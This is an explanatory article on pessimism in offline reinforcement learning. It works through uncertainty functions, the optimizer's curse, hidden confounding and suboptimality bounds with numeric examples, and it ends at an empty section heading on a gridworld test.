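# Separating uncertainty estimation from decision making in offline reinforcement learning

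## What goes wrong when a policy is chosen from a fixed dataset?

In offline reinforcement learning, a program learns how to act from a fixed set of recorded experience, such as hospital treatment histories or logs of human driving, and can't try anything out itself. These records usually describe some situations thousands of times and others once or never, so the program's estimates are much less reliable for some situations than for others. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare, 2020) proposes measuring this uncertainty separately from deciding what to do. In its analysis, an uncertainty function computed from the data bounds how far off an estimate could be, and a separate decision rule uses the estimates and bounds to choose how to act.

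### States, actions and values

Reinforcement learning treats a task as a series of steps. At each step the environment is in some state, the learner takes an action, and the environment returns a numerical reward and moves to a new state. For example, suppose a patient is either ill or well each day, and on ill days the doctor can wait or treat. A well day earns a reward of 1. An ill day earns 0.2 if the doctor waits and 0 if the doctor treats, because treatment has side effects. The patient recovers by the next morning with probability 0.5 after treatment and 0.1 after waiting, and patients who recover stay well. These states, actions, rewards and probabilities of moving between states make up a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

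A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a set of probabilities over actions, for every state. "Always treat" and "always wait" are both policies for the ill patient. To compare policies, we add up the rewards each would bring, giving less weight to later rewards. A reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γ^t, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The expected discounted sum from a given state onwards is the policy's value in that state, and the expected discounted sum from the start of the task is its expected return. With γ = 0.9, a patient who is well now and stays well earns a reward of 1 at each step, for a value of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. This is the highest possible value when rewards lie between 0 and 1, because the discounted sum never exceeds 1/(1 − γ).

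For other states the Bellman equation gives the value without any infinite sum:

V(s) = r(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′)

Here a is the action that the policy takes in state s, r(s, a) is the expected reward, and the sum runs over the possible next states s′, weighted by their probabilities. The value of a state is the expected immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the next state. For "always treat", the equation is V(ill) = 0 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × V(ill)), which gives about 8.2. For "always wait", it is V(ill) = 0.2 + 0.9 × (0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × V(ill)), which gives about 5.8. Treatment is the better policy even though waiting gives a higher immediate reward.

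Value iteration, a standard algorithm, can find the best policy without listing all of them. It starts with a guess at the value of each state and repeatedly replaces each guess with the largest value that any action gives on the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, describe the algorithm using Q-values, which are the values of taking a particular first action in a given state. Each round multiplies the worst error by at most γ, so the guesses converge quickly to the optimal values.

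### Records that cannot grow

That arithmetic uses the true rewards and probabilities, which in practice the learner has to estimate. In the offline setting, it estimates them from a fixed dataset, a list of recorded states, actions, rewards and next states that it cannot add to. The behaviour policy is the policy, or mixture of policies, that produced the records. In the example, it is whatever the hospital's doctors usually did.

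Suppose that they nearly always treated. The hospital's records cover 500 ill days with treatment, after 250 of which the patient recovered, and a single ill day spent waiting, after which the patient also happened to recover. The simplest way to use these records is to replace the unknown probabilities with observed frequencies. The estimated recovery rate is then 0.5 for treatment, which is right, and 1 for waiting, which is far too high. With these estimates, the Bellman equation gives a value of 8.2 for treating and 0.2 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.2 for waiting. A naive method, which treats estimates from the data as exact and picks the policy with the highest estimated value, therefore chooses waiting. Its suboptimality, the expected return of the best policy minus that of the chosen one, is about 2.4 for a patient who starts out ill.

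A learner with access to patients could make the same mistake, but it would then wait with the next few patients, see most of them stay ill, and lower its estimate. Overestimating an action leads such a learner to try it more often, and the results correct the estimate. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) notes that standard algorithms such as Q-learning assume they can collect new data to correct estimation errors. When the dataset is fixed, they can't, so the overestimate based on one lucky patient is never corrected.

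*On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (Yin, Wang and Wang, 2025) argues that most practical problems do not allow new trials, because experiments in the real environment are often unsafe, illegal or costly. Chess and Go are exceptions, since a simulator can play as many games as needed. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) notes that training a neural network by trial and error often takes millions to billions of interactions, which no hospital or road network can supply.

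Choosing a good policy therefore depends heavily on coverage, which is how well the data represent the states and actions that a given policy would visit. The hospital's records cover "always treat" well and "always wait" hardly at all. Uniform coverage, as Yin and colleagues define it, requires the behaviour policy to have some chance of reaching every combination of state and action that any policy could reach. Single-policy coverage is a weaker condition that requires this only for the combinations that one optimal policy visits. Records from competent doctors tend to provide single-policy coverage, since they contain plenty about good treatment and little about treatments that no sensible doctor would give.

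A common measure of coverage is the concentrability coefficient, roughly the largest ratio between how often a policy visits a state and action and how often that pair appears in the data. Steier (2026), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, calls coverage the binding constraint in offline learning. If the policy visits a pair that never appears in the data, the coefficient is infinite, and no method can reliably improve on the existing policy without further assumptions.

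Poor coverage produces epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited knowledge. With only one record of waiting, the doctor does not know the recovery rate, but a few hundred more records would remove most of that uncertainty. After 500 records of treatment, the doctor knows the recovery rate to within a few percentage points but still cannot tell whether the next patient will recover. This remaining uncertainty is aleatoric, which means it comes from randomness in the environment and more data cannot reduce it. The amount of scatter in the data is a bad guide to which kind of uncertainty the doctor faces. The treatment records are evenly split between recovery and continued illness, while the single record of waiting shows no variation.

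### The thousand-action example

Buckman and colleagues illustrate the failure with a problem that requires no planning. It has one state and 1,000 actions, each with a reward of either 1 or 0. One good action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.99, and each of the other 999 does so with probability 0.01. The dataset contains 10,000 trials of the good action and one trial of each of the others, so about 91 percent of the trials are of the best action. The learner's task is to choose the action with the highest expected reward.

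The naive method picks the action with the highest sample mean. Each of the 999 bad actions was tried once, so its sample mean is 1 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise. On average about ten of them have a sample mean of 1, and the chance that none does is 0.99^999, or about 0.00004. The good action's sample mean will be very close to 0.99. It can equal 1 only if all 10,000 of its trials returned 1, which has probability 0.99^10,000, or about 2 × 10^−44. The naive method therefore almost always chooses an action whose true mean is 0.01 and loses 0.98 in expected reward, the largest possible loss in this environment.

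More data about the good action makes the naive method less likely to choose it. With only ten trials, the good action would have a perfect record about 90 percent of the time. It would then tie with the ten or so lucky bad actions, and breaking the tie at random would give the naive method about a 9 percent chance overall of choosing well. With 10,000 trials, that chance is close to zero. More data about the bad actions would help, because three trials of each would reduce the probability that any of them has a perfect record to about one in a thousand. That would take only 2,997 trials, compared with the 10,000 already in the dataset, but an offline learner cannot collect new data.

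The example also shows that coverage is a matter of degree. Every action appears in the data, so coverage is uniform in the strict sense, but the concentrability coefficient is 1.1 for a policy that always takes the good action and 10,999 for a policy that always takes one of the others.

The remedy is to take account of how much each sample mean could be off. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, applies to the mean of n independent draws that lie between 0 and 1. It puts the probability that the sample mean differs from the true mean by more than ε at no more than 2·exp(−2nε²). The learner wants a statement that holds for all 1,000 actions together, with an overall error probability of 0.05. The chance that at least one of several bounds fails is at most the sum of their separate chances, so it is enough to allow each action an error probability of 0.05/1,000. Setting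 2·exp(−2nε²) equal to that and solving for ε gives

ε = √( ln(2 × 1,000 / 0.05) / 2n ) ≈ 2.30 / √n

The margin is 0.023 for 10,000 trials and 2.30 for one trial, where it exceeds the whole range of possible rewards. Subtracting the margin from the sample mean gives a lower confidence bound, and the true mean is unlikely to be below it.

| Actions | True mean | Trials | Sample mean | Margin | Lower bound |
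|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The good action | 0.99 | 10,000 | about 0.99 | 0.023 | about 0.97 |
| Single trial, paid (about 10 actions) | 0.01 | 1 | 1 | 2.30 | −1.30 |
| Single trial, did not pay (about 989 actions) | 0.01 | 1 | 0 | 2.30 | −2.30 |

A learner that ranks actions by their lower bounds picks the good one. Unless the 5-percent event has occurred, the chosen action's true mean is at least about 0.97. A negative lower bound carries no information, since every reward is at least 0, and a single trial of an action justifies no stronger conclusion. Buckman and colleagues describe the rule as acting as if the world were the worst one the data allow.

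The rule can reject a better action because the dataset contains too few trials of it. Even if an untested action always succeeded, it would need nearly 4,900 recorded trials before its lower bound exceeded that of the good action. Here the learner could lose at most about 0.03 by avoiding such an action, because 0.97 is already close to the maximum. If the well-recorded action had been mediocre, the same caution would have kept the learner from choosing a much better one.

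### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes a general form of this failure, which does not depend on rewards of 0 and 1 or on a thousand options. In the paper's setting, an analyst estimates the value of several projects and recommends the one with the highest estimate. The chosen project should be expected to fall short of its estimate even when every estimate is unbiased, that is, correct on average. The largest estimate is at least as large as the estimate for the project that is truly best. On average, then, it is at least as large as the best true value, and the chosen project cannot be worth more than that. The shortfall arises because choosing the highest estimate favours options whose errors happened to be positive.

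The simplest illustration in *The Optimizer's Curse* has three projects, all worth exactly zero, with independent estimates whose errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so an analyst who picks that project expects 0.85 on average and gets zero. This disappointment shrinks as the true values move further apart, because estimation errors then determine the ranking less often. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) fixes a simulation error in the original paper and shows that the disappointment shrinks more slowly than first reported. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54 rather than 0.22, and the analyst picks the best project 73 percent of the time.

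The analyst with three worthless projects is disappointed but has lost nothing by choosing one over another. The curse leads to worse choices when some estimates are much less reliable than others. Jin and colleagues study actions whose rewards carry normally distributed noise of variance 1, so the sample mean of an action with N trials has an error of variance 1/N. An action with 100 trials is typically off by 0.1, and one with a single trial by 1. The action with the highest sample mean therefore tends to be one with few trials, because its estimate is noisier. They call this a spurious correlation between the chosen policy and the errors in its estimate, which arises because both come from the same data. If the learner had picked its action independently of those errors, they would average out to zero.

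Smith and Winkler's own remedy is Bayesian. The analyst starts with a prior belief about how good options usually are and pulls each estimate towards it, more strongly when there is less evidence. This also works for the thousand actions. With a uniform prior over success rates between 0 and 1, one success in one trial gives an estimate of 2/3, while the good action's estimate stays at 0.99, so the learner chooses it. But the result depends on the prior. A learner that initially expected untested actions to succeed more than 99% of the time would still choose badly. Hoeffding's inequality requires no prior, only independent rewards within known limits.

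The same effect is also called the winner's curse in auctions and post-decision surprise in management research (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2025, *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*). *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows that it can occur even with unlimited, noise-free data. The paper considers a treatment dose between 0 and 1 whose benefit rises steadily up to a dose of, say, 0.99 and then drops to zero at 1. A straight line through the origin fits this almost perfectly, with a mean squared error of about 0.3 percent of the squared maximum benefit. The line keeps rising, so optimisation picks a dose of 1, which lies in the one small region where the model is wrong. The predicted benefit there is close to the maximum, but the actual benefit is zero.

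A simulation of refugee resettlement, in which an algorithm assigns refugees to cities to raise employment, shows how much this can matter in practice. The simulated world was built so that no assignment could beat a random one. The usual evaluation method, which uses a fitted model to predict outcomes under the new assignments, still reported gains of around 60 percent. Published estimates for the real problem ran from 22 to 75 percent. The simulation does not prove those gains false, and after private correspondence about the critique, one of the original teams established gains by a method that does not rely on a fitted model of outcomes. But model-based evaluation is widespread. Of 55 papers in *Management Science* that reported improvements from data-driven policies, 53 used it, and 35 of those evaluated the policy with the same model that had produced it.

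### Why many states make it worse

A task with S states and A actions in each state has A^S deterministic policies, so the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states. Buckman and colleagues use an eight-by-eight grid with four possible moves on each square in their experiments, which gives 4^64 policies, or about 3 × 10^38. They compare choosing a policy to choosing one of the thousand actions. The data are likely to be just as lopsided, since they often come from a handful of similar policies, such as those of experts giving demonstrations.

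The analogy is imperfect because the thousand actions had separate data, while policies on a grid share theirs. There are only 256 combinations of square and move, and a record of one bears on every policy that uses it, so the number of policies overstates the number of independent chances to be wrong. The curse gets worse because the learner optimises in every state separately and can build a single policy from the most favourable error on each of the 64 squares.

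Suppose, for example, that each state has three equally good actions, that the choice among them doesn't affect the next state, and that the estimated reward of each action has an independent normal error with standard deviation σ. Picking the highest estimate inflates the value of one decision by 0.85σ on average, as with the three worthless projects. The Bellman equation then adds the inflation from the next state, discounted by γ, to the 0.85σ from the current one. With γ = 0.9, the total is 0.85σ / (1 − 0.9), or 8.5σ, ten times the inflation from a single decision.

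Actions missing from the data cause even larger errors. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes this effect in fitted Q-iteration, an algorithm that repeats the Bellman update by regression on a fixed dataset. The update uses the highest Q-value among all actions at the next state, including actions never tried there. The regression model has to extrapolate the Q-values of those untried actions. If an extrapolated value is too high, the update passes it back to earlier states as though it had been observed.

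Buckman and colleagues argue that most real tasks resemble the worst case. Bad policies vastly outnumber good ones, and no dataset of practical size is enough to estimate the value of more than a small share of policies accurately. Some poorly estimated policy will therefore look better than it is, and it will probably be bad, since most policies are. The argument is informal, and its strength depends on how varied the data are. Buckman and colleagues cite experiments on Atari video games by Agarwal, Schuurmans and Norouzi (2019), in which naive algorithms performed well when the dataset was extremely large and diverse but very poorly when it was smaller or less exploratory.

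## What does it mean to estimate uncertainty separately from choosing actions?

In the thousand-action example, a sharper inequality would have shrunk the margins of error without changing the rule for ranking actions. A less cautious learner could also have used the same margins to rank the actions differently. Buckman and colleagues describe separating uncertainty estimation from decision making as an analytical choice. They note that most earlier analyses computed epistemic uncertainty only implicitly, while deriving a bound. They instead define uncertainty by a property it must have, assume that a function with this property exists, and derive their results about decisions from that assumption. Calculating such a function from a dataset is a separate problem with several possible solutions.

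### Three uncertainty functions

The property concerns the Bellman update, which is the calculation on the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. Let v be any guess at the values of the states. The true update uses the unknown expected reward r and transition probabilities P, while the estimated update uses the average reward r̂ and the transition frequencies P̂ in the dataset. A Bellman uncertainty function u gives each state and action a number at least as large as the gap between the two updates:

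u(s, a) ≥ | r(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · v(s′) − r̂(s, a) − γ · Σ P̂(s′ | s, a) · v(s′) |

The inequality must hold for every state, every action and every possible v at once, with probability at least 1 − δ over the random draw of the dataset. The analyst chooses δ, which was 0.05 in the thousand-action example.

For a given policy π, a state-wise Bellman uncertainty function, u^π(s), bounds the gap between both updates in each state after they are averaged over the actions π might take there. A value uncertainty function, μ^π(s), bounds the discounted sum of these one-step gaps over the states π is expected to visit from s.

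The one-step gaps matter because they limit the error of a whole value estimate. Buckman and colleagues prove that the naive estimate of a policy's value differs from the true value by at most μ^π(s). The hospital example illustrates the proof. For an ill patient under "always wait", the naive estimate was 9.2 and the true value 5.8. We can apply both updates for an ill day spent waiting to the true values, which are 10 for a well patient and 5.8 for an ill one. The true update returns 5.8, because true values satisfy the Bellman equation. The estimated update returns 9.2, because it treats recovery as certain, so the one-step gap is 3.4. According to the records, the patient is ill for only one day, so this gap enters the sum once and accounts for the whole overestimate. In larger problems, gaps at different states can have opposite signs and partly cancel, so the error can be smaller than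 the sum of their sizes.

The visits in this sum follow the estimated transition probabilities, so the learner can calculate each state's weight. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) discusses an error bound that instead grows with the policy's concentrability coefficient, which depends on how often the policy would visit each state in the real environment. With a single state, the learner can calculate the coefficient from each action's share of the records. With many states, the coefficient depends on the unknown transition probabilities, so the learner can't evaluate the bound even though it is correct.

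A function can satisfy the definition of Bellman uncertainty and still be useless. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, both updates lie between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), so a function that returns 1/(1 − γ) everywhere satisfies the definition. With γ = 0.9, its value is 10 for an action with a million records and for one with none. A good uncertainty function has to be large enough where data are scarce and small where they are plentiful.

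### Building policy uncertainty from single steps

An uncertainty function for state-action pairs, u(s, a), is enough to construct the other two. Averaging it over the actions a policy takes gives a state-wise function, and summing that function over the policy's expected discounted state visits gives value uncertainty. Buckman and colleagues call an uncertainty function decomposable if it can be built this way.

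Suppose that the hospital's uncertainty is 0.5 for treating an ill patient, 10 for waiting, and 0 for a patient who is well. A policy that treats with probability 0.8 and waits otherwise has a state-wise uncertainty of 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.4 on an ill day. To get the value uncertainty of "always treat", we solve an equation with the same form as the Bellman equation:

μ(ill) = 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 × μ(ill)

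The answer is about 0.9. For "always wait" it is 10, because the records imply that the patient recovers after one day. Decomposability saves a lot of work in larger problems. On the eight-by-eight grid from the previous section, 256 numbers, one for each combination of square and move, determine the value uncertainty of all 4^64 policies.

This convenience can make the bounds looser, because averaging the uncertainties of separate actions ignores the chance that their errors offset each other. For a policy that chooses evenly between two actions, each recorded twice, a direct bound on the mixture can be about 30 percent smaller than the average of the separate bounds, before allowing for the larger number of policies that the direct bound has to cover. Buckman and colleagues suggest that bounding the error of the whole value estimate directly would be tighter still, because errors at different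 time steps can also offset each other. But the resulting function would no longer decompose by state, so algorithms that improve a policy state by state, such as policy iteration, would lose the guarantee of steady improvement that they need to converge.

### One table of estimates, four decision rules

An uncertainty function does not by itself determine which action to choose. Suppose a dataset yields the following estimates for three actions in a single-decision task.

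| Action | Estimate | Uncertainty | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| C | 0.66 | 0.08 | 0.58 | 0.74 |

The naive rule picks B, which has the highest estimate. A rule that picks the highest upper bound also picks B, whose upper bound is 1.00. The pessimistic rule from the thousand-action example picks C, which has the highest lower bound. A hospital might instead refuse any action with an uncertainty above 0.06, which would leave only A.

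Yin and colleagues write the pessimistic rule as choosing the action with the highest value of estimate − α · uncertainty, where α is the pessimism coefficient. For this table, the rule picks B when α is below about 0.18, C when α is between 0.18 and 2, and A when α is above 2. A learner that can run new trials would add the uncertainty instead of subtracting it. Trying B would then be worthwhile even if it turned out badly, because the result would narrow the widest interval in the table. An offline learner can't run new trials, and Steier concludes that optimism is counterproductive offline. The two kinds of learner can still use the same uncertainty function. Jin and colleagues build their pessimistic algorithm by reversing the sign of the bonus that online methods add to encourage exploration.

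Two pessimistic decision rules can lead to different actions even when they use the same uncertainty estimates. Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026), in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q*-Approximation and Partial Coverage*, give an example with two actions, x and y, and two possible worlds that both fit the data. In the first world, x is worth 1 and y is worth 0. In the second, x is worth 0.49 and y is worth 0.51. Under one rule, the agent chooses the action with the best worst case, which is x, since 0.49 is better than 0. Under another, common in work that estimates optimal values directly, the agent finds the world whose best action is worth least and takes that action. This is the second world, so the agent chooses y. Choosing y loses 1 if the first world is the real one, whereas choosing x loses only 0.02 if the second is.

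### What the division makes possible

The proofs use only the defining property, so the theorems apply to any function that has it. Buckman and colleagues bound the suboptimality of naive and pessimistic methods in terms of an unspecified uncertainty function. Jin and colleagues prove a result for any valid uncertainty measure, then show that a particular formula is valid when rewards and transitions are linear in known features. Substituting a tighter valid function into the same theorem gives a better guarantee without a new proof.

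The estimator can also improve while the rule stays fixed. Suppose more records of B had cut its uncertainty from 0.30 to 0.10 and left its estimate at 0.70. Its lower bound would rise to 0.60, and the pessimistic rule would switch from C to B. If uncertainty is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of records, this reduction would require nine times as many records of B, though a better inequality might achieve part of it with the existing records. Jiang and Xie point out that Jin and colleagues' algorithm can benefit directly from advances in uncertainty estimation for ordinary regression, a much larger field than offline reinforcement learning.

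Liu and colleagues take the division further and bound suboptimality by the sum of two terms. One measures how far the plausible value functions could be from the truth, and the other measures how hard it is to choose a good policy given the remaining ambiguity. For each term, they identify three alternative conditions that control it. Pairing a condition for one term with a condition for the other gives nine settings in which learning is possible, only two of which earlier work had covered. They also prove that accurate value estimates alone are not always enough for a good decision.

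Separate components make it easier to locate a failure. If B's true value were 0.35, it would fall outside the interval from 0.40 to 1.00, and the uncertainty estimate would be at fault. If it were 0.95, every interval in the table could be correct, yet the pessimistic rule would still have rejected a much better action. A tighter uncertainty estimate might have prevented this loss, but given these intervals, the rule caused it. This diagnosis requires knowing B's true value, which researchers can measure in a simulator but a hospital cannot determine from its records alone.

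### The value function inside the bound

The table had only one decision, so each uncertainty was a fixed number. When actions have later consequences, the error of an update depends on the value function v that goes into it. Buckman and colleagues require their bound to hold for every v, which is demanding. Suppose a state-action pair has 100 records and leads to any of a million equally likely next states. The records almost certainly show 100 different next states. If v is 10 at those states and 0 at all others, the estimated average value of the next state is 10, while the true average is 0.001. With γ = 0.9, a bound that holds for every v must therefore be at least about 9, hardly better than the trivial 10. If a single v is chosen before anyone sees the data, Hoeffding's inequality with δ = 0.05 gives a margin of about 1.4.

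Buckman and colleagues' example function, based on Hoeffding's inequality, covers all state-action pairs but not all value functions, so strictly it meets their definition only for a value function v fixed in advance. Bounding the transition probabilities themselves would cover every v, but they avoid this because it would widen the bound by a factor of roughly √S, where S is the number of states. Their error bound for a policy uses only that policy's true value function, which does not depend on the data. But a guarantee for all policies has to cover exponentially many such functions, and a standard union bound over them also widens the bound by a factor of about √S.

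Jin and colleagues ask for less. Their tasks last a fixed number of steps, H, and their algorithm works backwards from the last step. At step h, it applies the estimated update to V̂, the value function that it has just computed for step h + 1. Their uncertainty quantifier Γ has to satisfy

| estimated update of V̂ − true update of V̂ | ≤ Γ(s, a)

for all states, actions and steps, with probability at least 1 − ξ, where ξ plays the role of δ. The bound need not hold for value functions that the algorithm never produces.

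However, V̂ is computed from the same dataset as the estimated update, so a bound for a function fixed in advance does not apply to it. Its values may be higher at next states that happened to appear in the records, as v's were in the example with a million states. Jin and colleagues' main proof covers every value function in a class that must contain V̂, which requires a larger penalty. Alternatively, they split the recorded trajectories into H parts and use a different part at each step, so that V̂ is independent of the records used to update it. For a linear model with d features, splitting reduces the multiplier in the penalty from the order of dH to the order of √d · H, ignoring logarithmic factors. With 100 features, the multiplier becomes ten times smaller, but each step has only 1/H of the data.

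The decision rule also affects what the estimator has to do. The algorithm computes V̂ at later steps by subtracting uncertainty and assuming that the learner will act pessimistically there. A different pessimism coefficient would therefore change V̂ and the error that Γ has to bound at earlier steps. Jiang and Xie describe a related difficulty when the learner fits values by regression. Each round's targets contain the previous round's penalties, so they may lie outside the family of functions that the regression can represent. The usual assumption, that updating any function in the family gives another function in the family, is then too weak. Although a proof can assume a valid uncertainty function, a program often has to alternate between calculating uncertainties and choosing actions.

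### Hidden confounders and changed environments

Every bound so far concerns sampling error, the difference between averages in the records and the averages that unlimited records of the same kind would give. These bounds apply to a new policy only if the recorded rewards and next states come from the environment where that policy will act. Buckman and colleagues assume independent draws from the true environment for each recorded state and action. Jin and colleagues let the recorded actions be chosen in any way, even adversarially, as long as the outcomes follow the true rewards and transition probabilities given the recorded state and action.

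A hidden confounder breaks this condition. It is an unrecorded factor that influences both the action taken and its outcome. Suppose that a different hospital's records show doctors treating half of their ill patients. Recovery follows 40 percent of the time after treatment and 60 percent of the time after waiting. Two different worlds fit these records:

| | World 1: no hidden factor | World 2: unrecorded severity |
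|---|---|---|
| Patients | all alike | half severe, half mild |
| Share treated | 50% | 90% of severe, 10% of mild |
| Recovery after treatment | 40% | 35% if severe, 85% if mild |
| Recovery after waiting | 60% | 15% if severe, 65% if mild |
| Recovery if everyone is treated | 40% | 60% |
| Recovery if no one is treated | 60% | 40% |

In World 2, treatment raises the chance of recovery by 20 percentage points for every patient, but treated patients do worse in the records because nine out of ten of them were severe cases. A million more records would give the same frequencies in both worlds. The uncertainty function would shrink towards zero around the estimates of 40 and 60 percent, and a pessimistic rule would recommend waiting, which is the wrong choice if World 2 is the real one.

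Pace, Yèche and colleagues (2024), in *Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding*, call this kind of ignorance delphic uncertainty. "Nonidentifiable" means that the data cannot determine which world is real. The paper splits the variance of a value estimate into an aleatoric part, an epistemic part and a delphic part, which is the variance of the expected value across worlds that fit the data. If the two worlds above are equally likely, the recovery rate under "always wait" is either 60 or 40 percent, so its delphic standard deviation is 10 percentage points no matter how many records there are.

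To estimate this quantity, they train an ensemble of models that reproduce the recorded behaviour under different assumptions about the hidden factor. They multiply the variance of the models' value estimates by a coefficient and subtract the result during the Bellman update. This keeps the estimator and the penalty separate, as before, but the variance is not a high-probability bound on the error. It reflects only the models in the ensemble, which could all be wrong in the same direction.

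In a simulation of sepsis treatment, the doctors knew whether a patient had diabetes, but the dataset did not record it. Epistemic uncertainty fell as Pace and colleagues added trajectories, but delphic uncertainty did not. Delphic uncertainty rose with the strength of the confounding, which they measure by how many times more likely an action is under one value of the hidden factor than under another. (In World 2 this ratio is 9, since doctors treat 90 percent of severe cases and 10 percent of mild ones.) Delphic uncertainty was highest for drugs that raise blood pressure, the only simulated treatment whose effect depended on diabetes.

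The researchers also used records of more than 33,000 stays in intensive care and hid up to 14 recorded variables from the learner. With none hidden, their method scored 67.6 and conservative Q-learning, a widely used pessimistic algorithm, scored 68.2, a difference within the margin of error. With all 14 hidden, their method fell to 62.2 and conservative Q-learning to 59.3, so the extra penalty recovered part of the loss. These scores come from off-policy evaluation, which estimates a policy's return from data that other policies produced, so no patient received the recommended treatments. The researchers had hidden the variables themselves, so the evaluation could still use them, which would be impossible with factors that no one recorded.

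Hidden confounding also occurs outside medicine. *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (2026) cites mismatched sensors, for example when the policy that produced the data could observe something that the dataset leaves out. It finds that the values learned by conservative Q-learning do not correct for hidden confounding.

A changed environment causes a similar failure. If a hospital adopts a new version of a drug, a large set of old records can give a precise estimate of how well the old version worked, but that estimate may not apply to the new one. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) handles such problems in two stages. It first uses causal assumptions to determine how to recover the effects of actions in the target setting from observable data. It then builds a set of estimates that are statistically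 plausible given the records, and chooses the policy with the best worst-case outcome across that set. Pessimism in the second stage protects against errors from having too few records, but if the causal assumptions in the first stage are wrong, more data will only make the set converge on the wrong answer.

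## How does subtracting uncertainty guard against poorly covered data?

When the data come from the environment where the policy will act, sampling error can still make the learner's estimates wrong, but a valid uncertainty function bounds the error. Buckman and colleagues use this bound to explain why subtracting uncertainty helps, starting with a theorem about any choice based on imperfect scores.

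### Overestimates and underestimates

Let f(x) be the true worth of an option x, and let f̂(x) be the score that the decision maker uses in its place. Call the best option x* and the option with the highest score x̂. The regret is f(x*) − f(x̂), the worth lost by trusting the scores. To bound it, we take any option x and add and subtract two scores:

f(x*) − f(x̂) = [f(x*) − f̂(x)] + [f̂(x) − f̂(x̂)] + [f̂(x̂) − f(x̂)]

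The middle bracket is never positive, because x̂ has the highest score, so we can drop it. The last bracket is the amount by which the score overestimates the chosen option, which is at most the largest overestimate of any option. We can split the first bracket into two parts by adding and subtracting f(x). One part is how much worse x is than the best option, and the other is how much the score underestimates x. Since the argument works for every x, we can use the x that gives the smallest total:

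f(x*) − f(x̂) ≤ inf { [f(x*) − f(x)] + [f(x) − f̂(x)] } + sup { f̂(x) − f(x) }

The infimum (inf) is the smallest value over all options, and the supremum (sup) is the largest. The infimum term is small if at least one good option isn't scored far too low, but the supremum term is small only if no option is scored far too high.

In the thousand-action example, the naive method uses sample means as scores. The highest score is 1, which belongs to a lucky bad action, so the infimum term is 0.99 − 1 = −0.01. That action's true mean is 0.01, so the supremum term is 1 − 0.01 = 0.99. The bound is therefore 0.98, which equals the naive method's regret. If the scores are lower confidence bounds instead, the good action's score is about 0.02 too low and no action's score is too high, so the regret is at most about 0.02. The scores of the 999 bad actions are between 1.3 and 2.3 too low, but this does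 no harm because those actions are bad choices anyway.

Buckman and colleagues also show that no smaller bound of this form holds in general. Their example has two options, worth 0 and 1, that both score 1. If the decision maker breaks the tie in favour of the worthless option, the regret and the bound are both 1. (Their appendix breaks the tie the other way, which would make the regret 0 and appears to be a slip.)

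### Guarantees for naive and pessimistic methods

To apply the theorem to offline learning, we let the options be policies, f a policy's expected return, and f̂ its estimated return. The naive estimate of a policy π is off by at most its value uncertainty μ^π, in either direction. With probability at least 1 − δ, this gives

suboptimality of the naive method ≤ inf { shortfall of π + μ^π } + sup μ^π

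where the shortfall of π is the best policy's expected return minus that of π. A few expert demonstrations can make the infimum term small, but they do little for the supremum term, which depends on the policy that the data cover worst.

A pessimistic method subtracts α · u^π(s) from every Bellman update, where u^π is the state-wise Bellman uncertainty and α is the pessimism coefficient. This has the same effect as lowering the reward at each step, so the deductions add up over the policy's expected visits in the same way that rewards do. The total deduction is α · μ^π. Since the naive estimate was at most μ^π too high, the new one is at most (1 − α) · μ^π too high. It can also be up to (1 + α) · μ^π too low. For α between 0 and 1, the bound becomes

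suboptimality ≤ inf { shortfall of π + (1 + α) · μ^π } + (1 − α) · sup μ^π

Suppose the best policy has a value uncertainty of 0.1 and the worst-covered policy has one of 5. Using the best policy in the infimum term gives these bounds:

| α | First term | Second term | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 5.00 | 5.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 2.50 | 2.65 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |

Pessimism doubles the small term in the bound and removes the large one. The bound could be even smaller, because the infimum ranges over all policies. For example, another policy that falls short of the best by 0.05 and has an uncertainty of 0.01 gives a bound of 0.05 + 2 × 0.01 = 0.07 at α = 1.

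Raising α towards 1 never increases this bound, because no policy is more uncertain than the worst-covered one. Buckman and colleagues write that the best α generally lies between 0 and 1, but this does not follow from the bound. The claim may still be true of the returns that policies actually achieve, because an uncertainty function has to allow for the worst case and typical errors are much smaller.

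The deduction has to differ between policies to have any effect. Subtracting 3 from the estimated return of every policy leaves their ranking unchanged. It also raises the infimum term by 3 and lowers the supremum term by 3, so the bound stays the same. This is true even though subtracting a large enough constant turns every estimate into a valid lower bound. Similarly, if the dataset contains equally many trials of every action, Hoeffding's inequality gives every action the same margin, so a pessimistic learner facing a single decision makes the same choice as a naive one.

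### The gridworld test

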